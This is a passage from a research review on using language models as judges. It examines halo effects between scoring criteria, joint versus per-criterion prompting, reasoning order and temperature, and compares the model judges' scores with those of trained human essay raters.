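More recent experiments mostly examine whether judges respond to the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criterion while keeping 1,000 health conversations and their answers fixed. This should have reversed every verdict, but the verdict changed for only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small model, Mistral 7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and mistakes in its wording could explain some of the failures despite a manual check. Still, the result fits the suggestion that judges apply a general standard regardless of the criterion in the prompt.

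*Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) altered the contribution, soundness or presentation of research papers and had a model reviewer score all three qualities from 1 to 4. The scores moved by no more than 0.03 on average. Altering one quality barely affected the scores for the others, but the score for the altered quality barely moved either, so the result doesn't show whether the reviewer was free of a halo effect.

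Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure how often a verdict stays the same after an irrelevant edit and how often it changes after a relevant one. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. In settings where judges kept at least 90% of their verdicts after irrelevant edits, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of those edits but changed after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. The judges were better at detecting edits that made a claim cover more situations than edits that made it more certain. The study used a single criterion, so it doesn't measure spill between criteria, but both of its measures would be needed to tell whether a judge separates fluency from adequacy or barely reacts to either.

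## Language models and trained human raters compared on essays

Essays are useful for comparing halo effects in judge models and people, because trained raters have scored many essays on several criteria.

Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI grade your essays?*, compared five models with 37 teachers on 20 German school essays. Each model gave ten scores in one answer, covering the essay overall and qualities such as plot logic and spelling. Scores on different criteria correlated more strongly for GPT-3.5 (nearly all correlations at least 0.8) and GPT-4o (at least 0.75) than for the teachers. The correlations for o1, an early reasoning model, were lower and closer to the teachers'.

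The correlations between criteria were lower still for Llama 3 and Mixtral. Noise explains this better than the suggestion by Seßler and colleagues that these models may have judged each criterion more independently. Scores from repeated runs of either model on the same essay agreed no more than scores from runs on different essays.

### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters*, an August 2026 audit by the independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, is much larger. Sunkavalli also pre-registered it, fixing the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting any scores, although no outside body confirmed the date.

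The audit covers 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, and 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored each Portuguese essay three times, each time rating all five of the exam's criteria in one answer. The 100-token limit left room for the scores but not for written reasoning, so the audit did not test chain-of-thought prompts.

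Sunkavalli measured the judges' residual halo, the correlation between criteria that a Rasch model leaves unexplained. It averaged 0.264 on the Portuguese essays. The table also gives each judge's agreement with human scores on the same criterion as a weighted kappa, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones.

| Judge | Residual halo | Agreement with humans |
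|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Nova Pro | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Nova Lite | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

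A judge's agreement with human scores is a poor guide to its halo. The two Llama models agree equally well with the human scores, but one has more than twice as much residual halo as the other. Newer versions don't always have less residual halo. Nova 2 Lite has about twice as much as Nova Lite. Kappa also falls when a judge is too harsh. Claude Sonnet 4.6's totals averaged 189 points below the human totals on a 1,000-point scale, which may explain why its agreement is low even though its halo is modest.

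### The registered comparison with people

The human scores for the Portuguese essays could not serve as a baseline because nobody recorded which person scored which essay. The scores come from websites that correct practice essays. Their residual halo was 0.48, higher than that of every judge except Nova 2 Lite, but part of it may come from mixing strict and lenient raters. A strict rater lowers all five scores for an essay, and the statistical model can't correct for this unless the raters are identified.

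Sunkavalli therefore compared the judges with people who had scored other essays. ASAP sets 7 and 8 have separate scores on several criteria from two trained raters. The raters' residual halo ranged from 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7, was 0.26 on set 8, and averaged 0.148 overall. The judges' mean of 0.264 was 0.116 higher, just above the registered margin of 0.10. Five of the twelve judges exceeded the margin individually.

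This is weak evidence that the judges have more halo than people. The registration did not precisely define a pass, and the result depends on averaging two very different human figures. If only the human figure for set 8 is used, the judges have no more halo than people. The model and human data also differ in language, essays and criteria, any of which could affect residual halo.

### The same essays and criteria

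After an independent reviewer objected to the mismatch, Sunkavalli had eleven of the judges score sets 7 and 8 on the criteria that the human raters had used. (The provider had withdrawn access to Claude Sonnet 4 by then.) For each set, one statistical model covered the scores of judges and people together. The result reversed:

| Essay set | Judges: range | Judges: median | The two human raters |
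|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On set 7, no judge had more residual halo than either human rater. On set 8, Nova Pro and Qwen3 32B fell between the two raters, and the other nine judges were below both.

Sunkavalli still calls the question unresolved. The human scores are the same as in the registered comparison, but their residual halo is much higher when the fit includes the judges, so residual halo depends more on the choice of fit than on whether the rater is a person or a model. Sunkavalli also added the check after seeing the first result, and admits that a result favouring the judges might not have prompted one.

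The joint fit may also have made the people look worse. Eleven of the thirteen raters in each fit were language models, so the estimate of an essay's quality came mostly from their scores. If people think an essay is better than those scores suggest, their own scores will be higher than expected on every criterion. The method counts this as halo even if the people are right and have judged each criterion separately.

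This effect could produce a residual halo of about 0.42 for the people and 0.02 for the models even if nobody had a halo effect. These figures assume that the people share one opinion of each essay's overall quality, that the models share another, and that the gap between the two opinions varies from essay to essay as much as the error in a single score does. Something like this may have happened on set 7, where the two people agreed with each other better than the best judge agreed with one of them. A fit with equal numbers of people and models would be fairer.

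The audit therefore gives no good reason to believe that these judges have more halo than trained raters, but it doesn't show that they have less. In a smaller study that offers a rough check, *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025), ten models and two certified raters scored 120 responses by learners of Chinese. Across three criteria and four tasks, Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when scores are more strongly correlated, ranged from 0.72 to 0.94 for the models and was 0.90 and 0.94 for the two human raters.

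### When an overall score matches a criterion better

Even if language model judges show no more halo effect than people, their scores on separate criteria may add little to an overall score, as Bannò and colleagues found. They used 140 essays on whether college students should have part-time jobs. Eighty trained raters had scored each essay overall and on ten criteria. The researchers kept only the twelve raters whose scores were neither too erratic nor too predictable, and combined those scores into one reference score per criterion.

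The models scored each criterion in a separate prompt, with no explanation, and gave an overall score in another. The table shows how closely both kinds of score matched the human reference on three criteria, using Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. Complexity covers vocabulary and grammar, logicality is whether the reasons support the conclusion, and willingness is how eager the writer seems to communicate.

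| Rater | Score requested | Complexity | Logicality | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Overall | 0.927 | 0.921 | 0.910 |
| GPT-4.1 | The criterion | 0.848 | 0.810 | 0.340 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Overall | 0.738 | 0.764 | 0.754 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | The criterion | 0.753 | 0.769 | 0.457 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Overall | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.724 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | The criterion | 0.814 | 0.824 | 0.554 |
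| One human rater | Overall | 0.763 | 0.762 | 0.750 |
| One human rater | The criterion | 0.737 | 0.723 | 0.696 |

GPT-4.1's overall score matched human complexity scores better than its complexity score did, and the same was true of a single human rater. For the other two models, the complexity and logicality scores matched human scores on those criteria better than the overall score did.

These figures can't show whether GPT-4.1 is bad at judging complexity. The reference scores for complexity correlated at 0.993 with the overall reference scores, so they contain almost no separate information about complexity. This may be partly because the instructions told raters to give the overall score first, which could have influenced their scores on the ten criteria. A judge that distinguished complexity from general quality would be marked down for it when compared with these reference scores.

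### Strengths and weaknesses within one essay

Bannò and colleagues propose comparing each essay's scores with one another instead of ranking the essays. They first standardise every criterion, so that 0 is the average essay and 1 is one standard deviation above it. They then subtract the essay's score on a criterion from its average over all ten:

Δ = average of the ten standardised scores − standardised score on the criterion.

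A criterion is a relative weakness of an essay if its Δ is at least one standard deviation above zero, and a relative strength if its Δ is at least one standard deviation below zero, with the standard deviation taken across essays. For example, an essay with an average score of 0.5 and a complexity score of 0.2 has a Δ of 0.3 for complexity. If the standard deviation of Δ for complexity is 0.15, complexity is a relative weakness of this essay, even though the essay is more complex than most.

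An overall impression that raises all ten standardised scores equally also raises their average, so Δ stays the same. A judge therefore can't do well on this test just by having a good general impression of each essay. The method also doesn't measure the strength of the halo effect, because a judge whose ten scores are nearly identical could still do well if the tiny differences between them are accurate.

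The results use a measure called F0.5, which combines how many of a rater's flags are right with how many of the true cases the rater finds, and gives more weight to the former. Flagging every essay would score 12.2 out of 100. These are the averages over the ten criteria:

| Rater | Weaknesses | Strengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.9 | 35.6 |
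| One human rater | 31.4 | 34.6 |
| Two human raters | 37.2 | 38.6 |
| Three human raters | 46.5 | 47.8 |

All three models do much better than indiscriminate flagging, so their criterion scores contain some information beyond an overall impression. They are about as good as one trained rater and worse than two. This comparison slightly favours the human raters because their scores helped form the reference.

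Bannò and colleagues conclude that models tend to be better at finding weaknesses and people better at finding strengths. The averages hardly support this. GPT-4.1 was the only model to beat a rater on weaknesses, and it beat just one, by about two points. Llama beat the same rater on strengths. Some results for individual criteria depend on very few essays. GPT-4.1 scored 45.5 for weaknesses in logicality, compared with 23.7 for one rater, by flagging just three of the 21 essays that had this weakness. For each criterion, the researchers also chose the cut-off that gave the best result on these same essays, which makes every rater look better than it would on new ones.

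### Changing the order of criteria for people

The experiments on language models in the previous section changed the order of the criteria to look for anchoring. Kim (2020), in *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing*, did much the same with people. Eleven newly trained Korean raters scored 30 essays by learners of English on a seven-point scale. They all used three orders, in separate sessions:

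- content, organisation, vocabulary, language use;
- the same four criteria in reverse;
- a random order.

Raters saw one criterion at a time on the screen and could not go back to change a score. They could no longer see their earlier scores, whereas in joint scoring a language model's earlier scores remain in its context.

Kim concludes that the random order reduced the halo effect, mainly because of the separation index. This index estimates how many distinct levels of difficulty the raters' scores reveal among the criteria, so a higher value should mean less halo. The other indices do not all agree:

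| Order | Average between-criteria correlation | Variance among a rater's four scores for an essay | Separation index | Raters flagged for halo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.76 | 0.66 | 4.68 | 4 |
| Reverse | 0.79 | 0.56 | 4.36 | 2 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.59 | 6.44 | 3 |

The random order looks best on correlation and separation, but the standard order has the most varied scores and the reverse order has the fewest flagged raters. The difference between 0.76 and 0.74 also depends on how the six correlations are averaged, since a plain average gives 0.73 for both orders.

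The separation index is also a doubtful measure of halo. It depends on whether raters score some criteria lower than others on average, but a constant gap between criteria does not affect the correlations between their scores.

Kim attributes the effect to related ideas that come to mind when judging one criterion, so the next score follows it more closely if the two criteria are alike. Content and organisation are next to each other in both fixed orders, as are vocabulary and language use. The correlations fit this explanation, but the differences are small. Content and organisation correlated at 0.90 and 0.89 in the fixed orders and 0.86 in the random one, and vocabulary and language use at 0.86, 0.86 and 0.83.

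The correlation changed more for criteria that are less alike. Content and vocabulary correlated at 0.60 when raters scored content first, but at 0.73 when they scored the two language criteria first. An early opinion of the language may have affected the later content scores. With eleven raters and 30 essays, the difference could also be due to chance, and a new experiment would be needed to confirm it. As with GPT-3.5's coherence scores, order seems to have a small effect at most, and most of the correlation remains whichever criterion comes first.

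Before the main experiment, four experienced teachers scored the same essays on one criterion per session, with at least a week between sessions. Their scores on different criteria correlated at 0.23 to 0.61, compared with 0.60 to 0.90 for the new raters. Separate sessions may have reduced the halo effect, but the teachers' experience could explain the difference equally well.

### One rater for each criterion

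*Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2012) isolated the effect of joint scoring more successfully. The study used 2,000 school essays and five groups of 40 trained raters. Four groups each scored a single criterion: development, organisation, voice or conventions (such as spelling and grammar). The fifth group scored all four. The first four groups each saw only their own criterion, so no rater's opinion of one quality could directly affect a score for another.

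The six correlations among the four criteria averaged 0.54 when different people scored each criterion and 0.67 when the same people scored all four. Less noise in the scores can't explain the higher average, since raters in the group that scored all four criteria agreed with each other slightly less than raters in the other groups did. The researchers did not assign raters to groups at random, but the groups had similar rates of agreement after training.

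Trained raters' scores are therefore more closely correlated when they judge several criteria together. The remaining correlation of 0.54 may reflect real similarities between the qualities, or an impression of each essay that different raters share. Lai and colleagues found signs of a common influence even among scores from raters who each judged only one criterion.

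## Joint scoring compared with a separate call for each criterion

Comparing raters who score one criterion with raters who score all four is much cheaper with judge models than with people.

### Half the residual halo

In a small test in *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges rescore 125 of the Portuguese essays with a separate call for each of the exam's five criteria (3,750 calls in all). On these essays, median residual halo was 0.31 with joint scoring and 0.16 with separate scoring. Five of the six judges showed less residual halo with separate scoring.

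This is direct evidence that giving all the scores in one answer causes some of the dependence between them. But the test was exploratory, since Sunkavalli added it after seeing the main results, and it covers a single exam. About half of the residual halo remained with separate calls. Anchoring can't explain that half, because no earlier scores were visible. The judge may form much the same impression each time it reads an essay, or some criteria may really overlap in ways that the statistical model doesn't capture.

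Noise could also have lowered the correlation. To cut it from 0.31 to 0.16, noise alone would have had to almost double the variance of the residuals. That would be a large increase, but the test can't rule it out because each judge scored each criterion only once per essay.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call hides the earlier scores, but it probably also removes the other criteria from the prompt, and it prevents a chance overreaction to an essay in one call from affecting the other four scores. Any of these changes could explain the improvement, so the test doesn't show that anchoring was the cause. Sunkavalli also gives no figures for how well the separate scores agreed with human scores.

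### Accuracy on nine datasets

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares agreement with human labels under joint and separate scoring, but not the correlation between criteria. Three judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) each gave 5,003 verdicts, one for every criterion of every text. They first judged each criterion in a separate call. Eight days later, they received all the criteria for a text at once and returned a verdict and an explanation for each. This table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label.

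| Dataset | Criteria per text | Luna: separate | Luna: joint | Gemini: separate | Gemini: joint | DeepSeek: separate | DeepSeek: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (chemistry answers) | 6.8 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 76.1 | 76.8 | 79.0 | 81.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 2.0 | 70.4 | 70.9 | 79.6 | 80.0 | 76.2 | 76.5 |
| ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 6 | 14.1 | 20.0 | 29.8 | 35.9 | 15.0 | 13.5 |
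| FED-Turn (dialogue turns) | 8 | 62.5 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 62.4 |
| FED-Dialogue (whole dialogues) | 10 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 60.5 | 57.9 | 50.0 | 53.0 |
| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) | 4 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 54.6 | 50.1 | 46.8 | 49.3 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 3 | 71.6 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 66.2 | 65.2 | 67.8 |
| USR-TC (dialogue replies) | 5 | 68.3 | 67.2 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 69.9 |
| USR-PC (dialogue replies) | 5 | 74.0 | 71.3 | 74.3 | 72.0 | 69.7 | 69.3 |

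Joint scoring did better in 13 of the 27 comparisons and worse in 11, with three ties. Only four differences have a 95% interval that excludes zero. Luna and Gemini gained about six points each on ELLIPSE, Luna lost 5.3 points on LFQA, and Gemini lost 4.5 on HelpSteer2. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the two gains remain significant.

Both losses are on datasets where accuracy is a poor measure of careful judgement. On HelpSteer2, a rule that ignores the reply matches 60.0% of the labels, which is higher than Gemini's accuracy with either method. On LFQA, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matches 68.1%, between Luna's two results.

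Part of the improvement on ELLIPSE came from greater leniency. All three judges scored these essays too low, and joint scoring reduced Luna's average shortfall from 1.28 levels to 1.05 and Gemini's from 0.77 to 0.67. Luna's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax and from 12.0% to 26.0% on vocabulary, but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. This would happen if the scores moved towards each other, with cohesion coming down and the rest going up, but the study did not test that explanation. If it is right, joint scoring improved agreement with humans by making the scores more alike.

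Without ELLIPSE, joint scoring lowered overall accuracy by 0.5 points for Luna and 0.7 for Gemini, and raised it by 1.2 for DeepSeek. All three differences could be due to chance.

Joint scoring changed 24.3% of Luna's verdicts, 11.6% of Gemini's and 22.6% of DeepSeek's. When the researchers repeated identical joint calls on a tenth of the texts, only 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of verdicts changed. Joint scoring therefore seems to affect verdicts beyond random variation, although the providers may also have updated the models during the eight days. Accuracy stayed similar because, overall, the new verdicts were right about as often as the ones they replaced.

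### How halo can fall without better agreement

Separate scoring can reduce halo without improving agreement on any criterion. In the simple model used earlier, a judge with an overall impression (h = 1) and no noise has a between-criteria correlation of 0.65 and an agreement with humans of 0.71. Suppose that half of the impression is a chance reaction that differs from call to call. In a joint answer, it raises or lowers every score together. In separate calls, each score gets its own chance reaction, so half of the impression turns into noise (h = 0.5, e = 0.5). The correlation becomes

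r = (0.3 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.40.

Agreement on each criterion stays at 0.71, because the errors are as large as before and merely no longer coincide.

Separate calls do make the average over the criteria more accurate. With joint scoring, the error in the average of four scores has a variance of 1, the same as for a single score. With separate scoring, the four chance reactions partly cancel, and the variance falls to 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 0.625. Separate calls may therefore improve a total score more than the score on any one criterion, and a table of accuracy by verdict would not show that benefit.

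### Yes-or-no checklists

Some studies find a much larger advantage for separate calls. *RubricEval* (2026) is a benchmark for judges that check whether an answer follows a list of instructions. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on the requirements an answer meets and on those it misses. When the judges explained themselves before each verdict, these were the results:

| Judge | Separate | Joint |
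|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 77.38% | 69.90% |
| GPT | 82.17% | 70.44% |

Without explanations, the gaps were about as large, at roughly 8 and 12 points.

The yes-or-no format can't fully explain these gaps. RiceChem and HealthBench also use yes-or-no questions, and joint scoring changed accuracy on them by −0.9 to +2.2 points. The studies also differ in their judges and in the difficulty of their checklists, and either could matter.

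Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested checklists for answers to medical and scientific questions. Judging all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and reduced agreement between repeated calls in seven of eight. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, became more lenient, passing more of the criteria that an answer met but also more of those it didn't meet. This shift was larger for criteria early or midway through the list than for those near the end. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

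These accuracy figures measure agreement with a majority vote of three stronger language models, not with human judgments, so a judge that made the same mistakes as those models would be marked correct.

Zhang and colleagues also used the verdicts to train small language models, which earned a reward for each criterion that an answer satisfied. Joint scoring produced the better model in only six of 16 comparisons, though many of the differences were tiny. In seven of eight settings, it also produced more ties in total reward between answers to the same question. The ties could reflect greater dependence between criteria, because a judge that tends to pass or fail everything gives few different totals. But a lenient judge also produces many ties, and the study has no measure that would separate the two explanations.

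### Dividing a rubric into parts

In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested whether breaking up a scoring rubric brings scores closer to those of human experts. They measured the average distance from the expert score as a share of the scale, so lower is better.

Criteria decomposition uses a language model to turn a rubric into a weighted set of criteria and subcriteria. Compared with a single prompt, it increased the error for all five judge models on both datasets where the researchers tried it. On school essays, errors ranged from 0.119 to 0.136 with the single prompt and from 0.136 to 0.180 with decomposition. On chatbot replies to harmful requests, they ranged from 0.098 to 0.146 with the single prompt and from 0.196 to 0.387 with decomposition.

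This result mainly suggests that an evaluator who needs only an overall score should ask for it directly. It does not show that joint scoring beats separate scoring, because the single prompt asked for one overall score and the experts also gave overall scores. The researchers also used artificial examples to help choose the weights, and these may not have resembled the real texts closely enough.

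The report's other method is closer to separate scoring. BioTAQ contains 48 answers to biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 points to check. The judge either graded an answer against the whole list in one call or checked each point in a separate call, and in the second case the researchers added up the results.

| Judge | One call | One call per point |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |
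| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |

The three smaller models did better with separate calls, and the two larger ones did slightly worse. There were so few answers that only the improvement for Claude 3.5 Haiku is large compared with the uncertainty. On another dataset, records of AI agents trying to order DNA, separate calls increased the error for all five models.

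Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to handle many criteria in one prompt, which fits the results for Qwen2.5-3B. But this can't explain every result. In *RubricEval*, the GPT judge was the more accurate of the two judges with separate calls, yet it lost more accuracy from joint scoring.

The report also found that errors with one call per point shrank as the lists grew longer. This is expected if errors on different points are largely unrelated and cancel in the total, but very few questions had long lists.

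### What joint scoring saves

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, joint scoring cut requests per judge from 5,003 to 1,021, but costs fell by much less. Output tokens in this table include the judges' hidden reasoning.

| Judge | Input tokens (millions): separate | Joint | Output tokens (millions): separate | Joint | Cost: separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 12.1 | 3.9 | 0.87 | 0.57 | $1.84 | $1.01 |
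| Gemini | 11.0 | 3.7 | 3.30 | 2.33 | $20.59 | $11.52 |
| DeepSeek | 11.2 | 3.7 | 4.25 | 2.94 | $4.18 | $3.40 |

Joint scoring cut input tokens by only about two thirds, because each joint request carried longer instructions and all the criteria. It cut output tokens by about a third at most, since the judge still had to reason about every criterion and explain every verdict. Output tokens made up most of the cost, so separate scoring cost 1.82 times as much as joint scoring for Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini and 1.23 times for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's saving may be smaller partly because the companies that processed its requests charged different prices.

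The texts in this study were short, so instructions made up much of the input. The saving should be larger for meeting minutes, where the transcript would make up most of it.

Evaluators may be able to keep some of that saving while using separate calls. Many providers charge less for the opening of a prompt if they have recently processed the same opening. In this study, each separate request gave the criterion before the text, so the discount covered the shared instructions but almost never the text. Putting the text first and the criterion last could extend the discount to the text.

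Separate calls can also be faster because they can run at the same time. The blog post *Using a multi-threaded prompt architecture to speed up LLM Judge evaluation* (2025) reports a test with six criteria in which parallel calls took about 38% less time than one joint call but used 241% more input tokens and 140% more output tokens. The test did not measure whether the scores were better.

### Seeing similar criteria together

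Joint scoring might also help a judge distinguish criteria that mean nearly the same thing. A model asked only about the relevance of meeting minutes may mark them down for leaving out a decision. If the prompt also defined adequacy, the model might count the omission under that criterion instead. No study discussed here tests this by scoring such criteria both jointly and separately and comparing each set of scores with human scores.

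In the closest test, Hu and colleagues tried to reduce confusion between criteria by adding the other criteria's definitions to a prompt for a single score, which helped only slightly. But the test covered confusion between criteria in general, not only between near-synonyms.

*CoAScore* (2023) gives the judge scores on related criteria, which a language model invents, before it scores the criterion of interest. When the researchers used the dataset's own other criteria instead, agreement with humans was lower on every criterion. The choice of extra criteria therefore seems to matter, but the comparison doesn't show whether giving the judge their definitions without their scores would help.

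In the AutoMin results, GPT-4 gave nearly identical scores for adequacy and relevance even though the prompt defined both. The organisers did not have GPT-4 score each criterion in a separate call, so the scores might have been just as similar with only one definition in each prompt.

The ELLIPSE results are weak evidence for joint scoring. Luna judged vocabulary and phraseology, two criteria that are easy to confuse, more accurately when it scored all six criteria together. But its accuracy on syntax rose even more, so a simpler explanation is that it became more lenient.

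A proper test would need three prompts: one definition with a request for one score, all the definitions with a request for one score, and all the definitions with a request for all the scores. Comparing the first two would show whether the extra definitions help, and comparing the last two would show the effect of also having to write the other scores.

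## Experiments on reasoning and agreement with human scores

Most experiments on reasoning have the judge score one criterion at a time and then measure agreement with human scores. These experiments can show whether reasoning improves agreement on fluency, but not whether it makes the fluency score less dependent on adequacy.

### Evaluation steps and explanations

G-Eval, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early attempt to use chain-of-thought prompting for scoring. A language model reads the definition of a criterion and writes a list of evaluation steps. The evaluator adds the list to the scoring prompt, and the judge replies with only a number, without writing any analysis of the text it scores.

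Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tested the steps separately from other ways of asking for a score. GPT-3.5 scored the SummEval summaries on one criterion per prompt, and the researchers averaged 20 answers for each score. These are the Pearson correlations with human scores:

| Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
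|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| Score only, with model-written steps | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
| Open question ("How coherent is the sample?") | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| Score-first, then an explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Reasoning-first | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

The model-written steps raised agreement with human scores on three criteria and lowered it on fluency. On Topical-Chat, a collection of chatbot replies, the steps made little difference on three criteria and lowered agreement on the fourth. Chiang and Lee weren't surprised, because the steps often paraphrased the instructions. Chiang and Lee also could not reproduce G-Eval's published correlations, even with its code and the GPT-4 answers that Liu and colleagues had released.

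Asking for an explanation helped much more, even when the model gave its score first. Averaged over the four criteria, the correlation was 0.35 for the score alone, 0.50 for score-first answers and 0.52 for reasoning-first answers. About 85% of the improvement therefore occurred when the explanation came after the score and could not influence it. Kendall's tau, which Chiang and Lee calculated separately for each article's summaries, averaged 0.36 for both orders.

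Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that expects to explain its score chooses one that is easier to explain. A simpler possibility is that the wording of the request changes the scores, which it can evidently do even when the model writes no explanation. GPT-3.5 mostly answered the open question with just a number, yet these numbers agreed with human scores better than those from the score-only prompt on every criterion except relevance.

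The Topical-Chat results do not settle which order is better. In the main table, reasoning-first answers have the higher Pearson correlation on all four criteria. But an appendix table, where the correlations are calculated differently, has the same four figures for reasoning-first answers, so one of the two rows was probably copied by mistake. In the appendix table, each order has the higher correlation on two criteria.

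A chain-of-thought prompt can make scores worse when it defines a criterion differently from the human raters' instructions. G-Eval's fluency prompt used a three-point scale and a definition unlike the one the raters had followed. This significantly lowered agreement when GPT-3.5 reasoned first, probably because the model then followed the written definition more closely. The AutoMin organisers' chain-of-thought prompt also departed from the annotators' definitions, so reasoning first might not have brought the model's scores closer to theirs.

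### Temperature and repeated answers

To test how reasoning interacts with temperature, Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score summaries at a range of temperatures, with and without reasoning first, and averaged ten answers each time. Without reasoning, agreement with experts was best at temperature 0 and fell steadily as the temperature rose. With reasoning, agreement improved sharply up to about 0.5 and then levelled off or fell. However, a single answer without reasoning at temperature 0 agreed with experts more closely than the best average of ten reasoned answers.

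Stureborg and colleagues think that higher temperatures help because the explanations become more varied, so their errors partly cancel. If the error in one answer has variance v, and the errors in any two answers correlate at ρ, the average of ten answers has an error variance of

v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/10).

At temperature 0 the ten answers are almost identical, so the correlation ρ between their scores is close to 1 and averaging them barely reduces the variance. If a higher temperature lowers ρ to 0.5, the variance of the average falls to 0.55v, where v is the variance of a single score. But v also grows as the model picks less likely words, and beyond some temperature this increase outweighs the benefit of a lower ρ.

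Chiang and Lee's figures fit this account. When the model reasoned before scoring, its average correlation with human scores over the four SummEval criteria was 0.45 at temperature 0.3, 0.47 at 0.7 and 0.52 at 1. When it gave the score first, the correlation stayed between 0.47 and 0.50, so scoring first did better at the lowest temperature. Some of the rise with reasoning first may come from averaging more answers, since the runs at temperature 1 used 20 answers and the others used five.

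The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. The prompt that Stureborg and colleagues published asks for a score first and then a rationale. If they used it for the runs without reasoning, the best judge in their experiment gave its score before its rationale, an order that also did well in Chiang and Lee's experiment.

### How one line of reasoning can discard information

Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score. The printed number shows only one of them. Suppose a judge scores two sets of minutes for fluency, without reasoning, and gives these probabilities:

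| | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Score of 5 | Most likely score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Minutes B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 4 | 3.6 |

An evaluator who reads only the most likely score sees a tie, but the probability-weighted average shows that the judge leans towards A.

Now suppose the judge writes an analysis first. Of all the analyses it might write about A, 60% lead firmly to a 4 and 40% lead firmly to a 5. Once the judge has written one of them, nearly all the probability is on a single score. If r stands for the analysis and x for the prompt,

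P(score | x) = sum over all r of P(r | x) · P(score | x, r),

and a single reasoned answer gives only one term of this sum. If the judge writes the likeliest kind of analysis for both sets of minutes, each gets a 4, and even the average can't separate them. Sampling many analyses would recover the 4.4 and the 3.6, but each one costs a full answer.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this narrowing. When GPT-4o scored answers on a nine-point scale, the standard deviation of its probabilities averaged about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 points with it. The researchers then checked how often judges gave the higher score to the better of two answers, counting a tie as half right. These are the percentages on RewardBench, a collection of such pairs:

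| Judge | Most likely score: with reasoning | Without | Average score: with reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Removing the reasoning improved results across the four judges by 6.5 points when using the average score, but by only 1.4 when using the most likely score, as the example suggests. Nearly all of the gain came from the three small judges, and reasoning made little difference for GPT-4o with either method. However, the small judges usually did better with reasoning when they picked the better of two answers directly instead of scoring each one.

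Wang and colleagues tested only one reasoning prompt in each setting and did not average several reasoned answers. Each prompt asked for a brief explanation, so the results provide little evidence about long reasoning. They also concern general preferences between answers, not scores on separate criteria.

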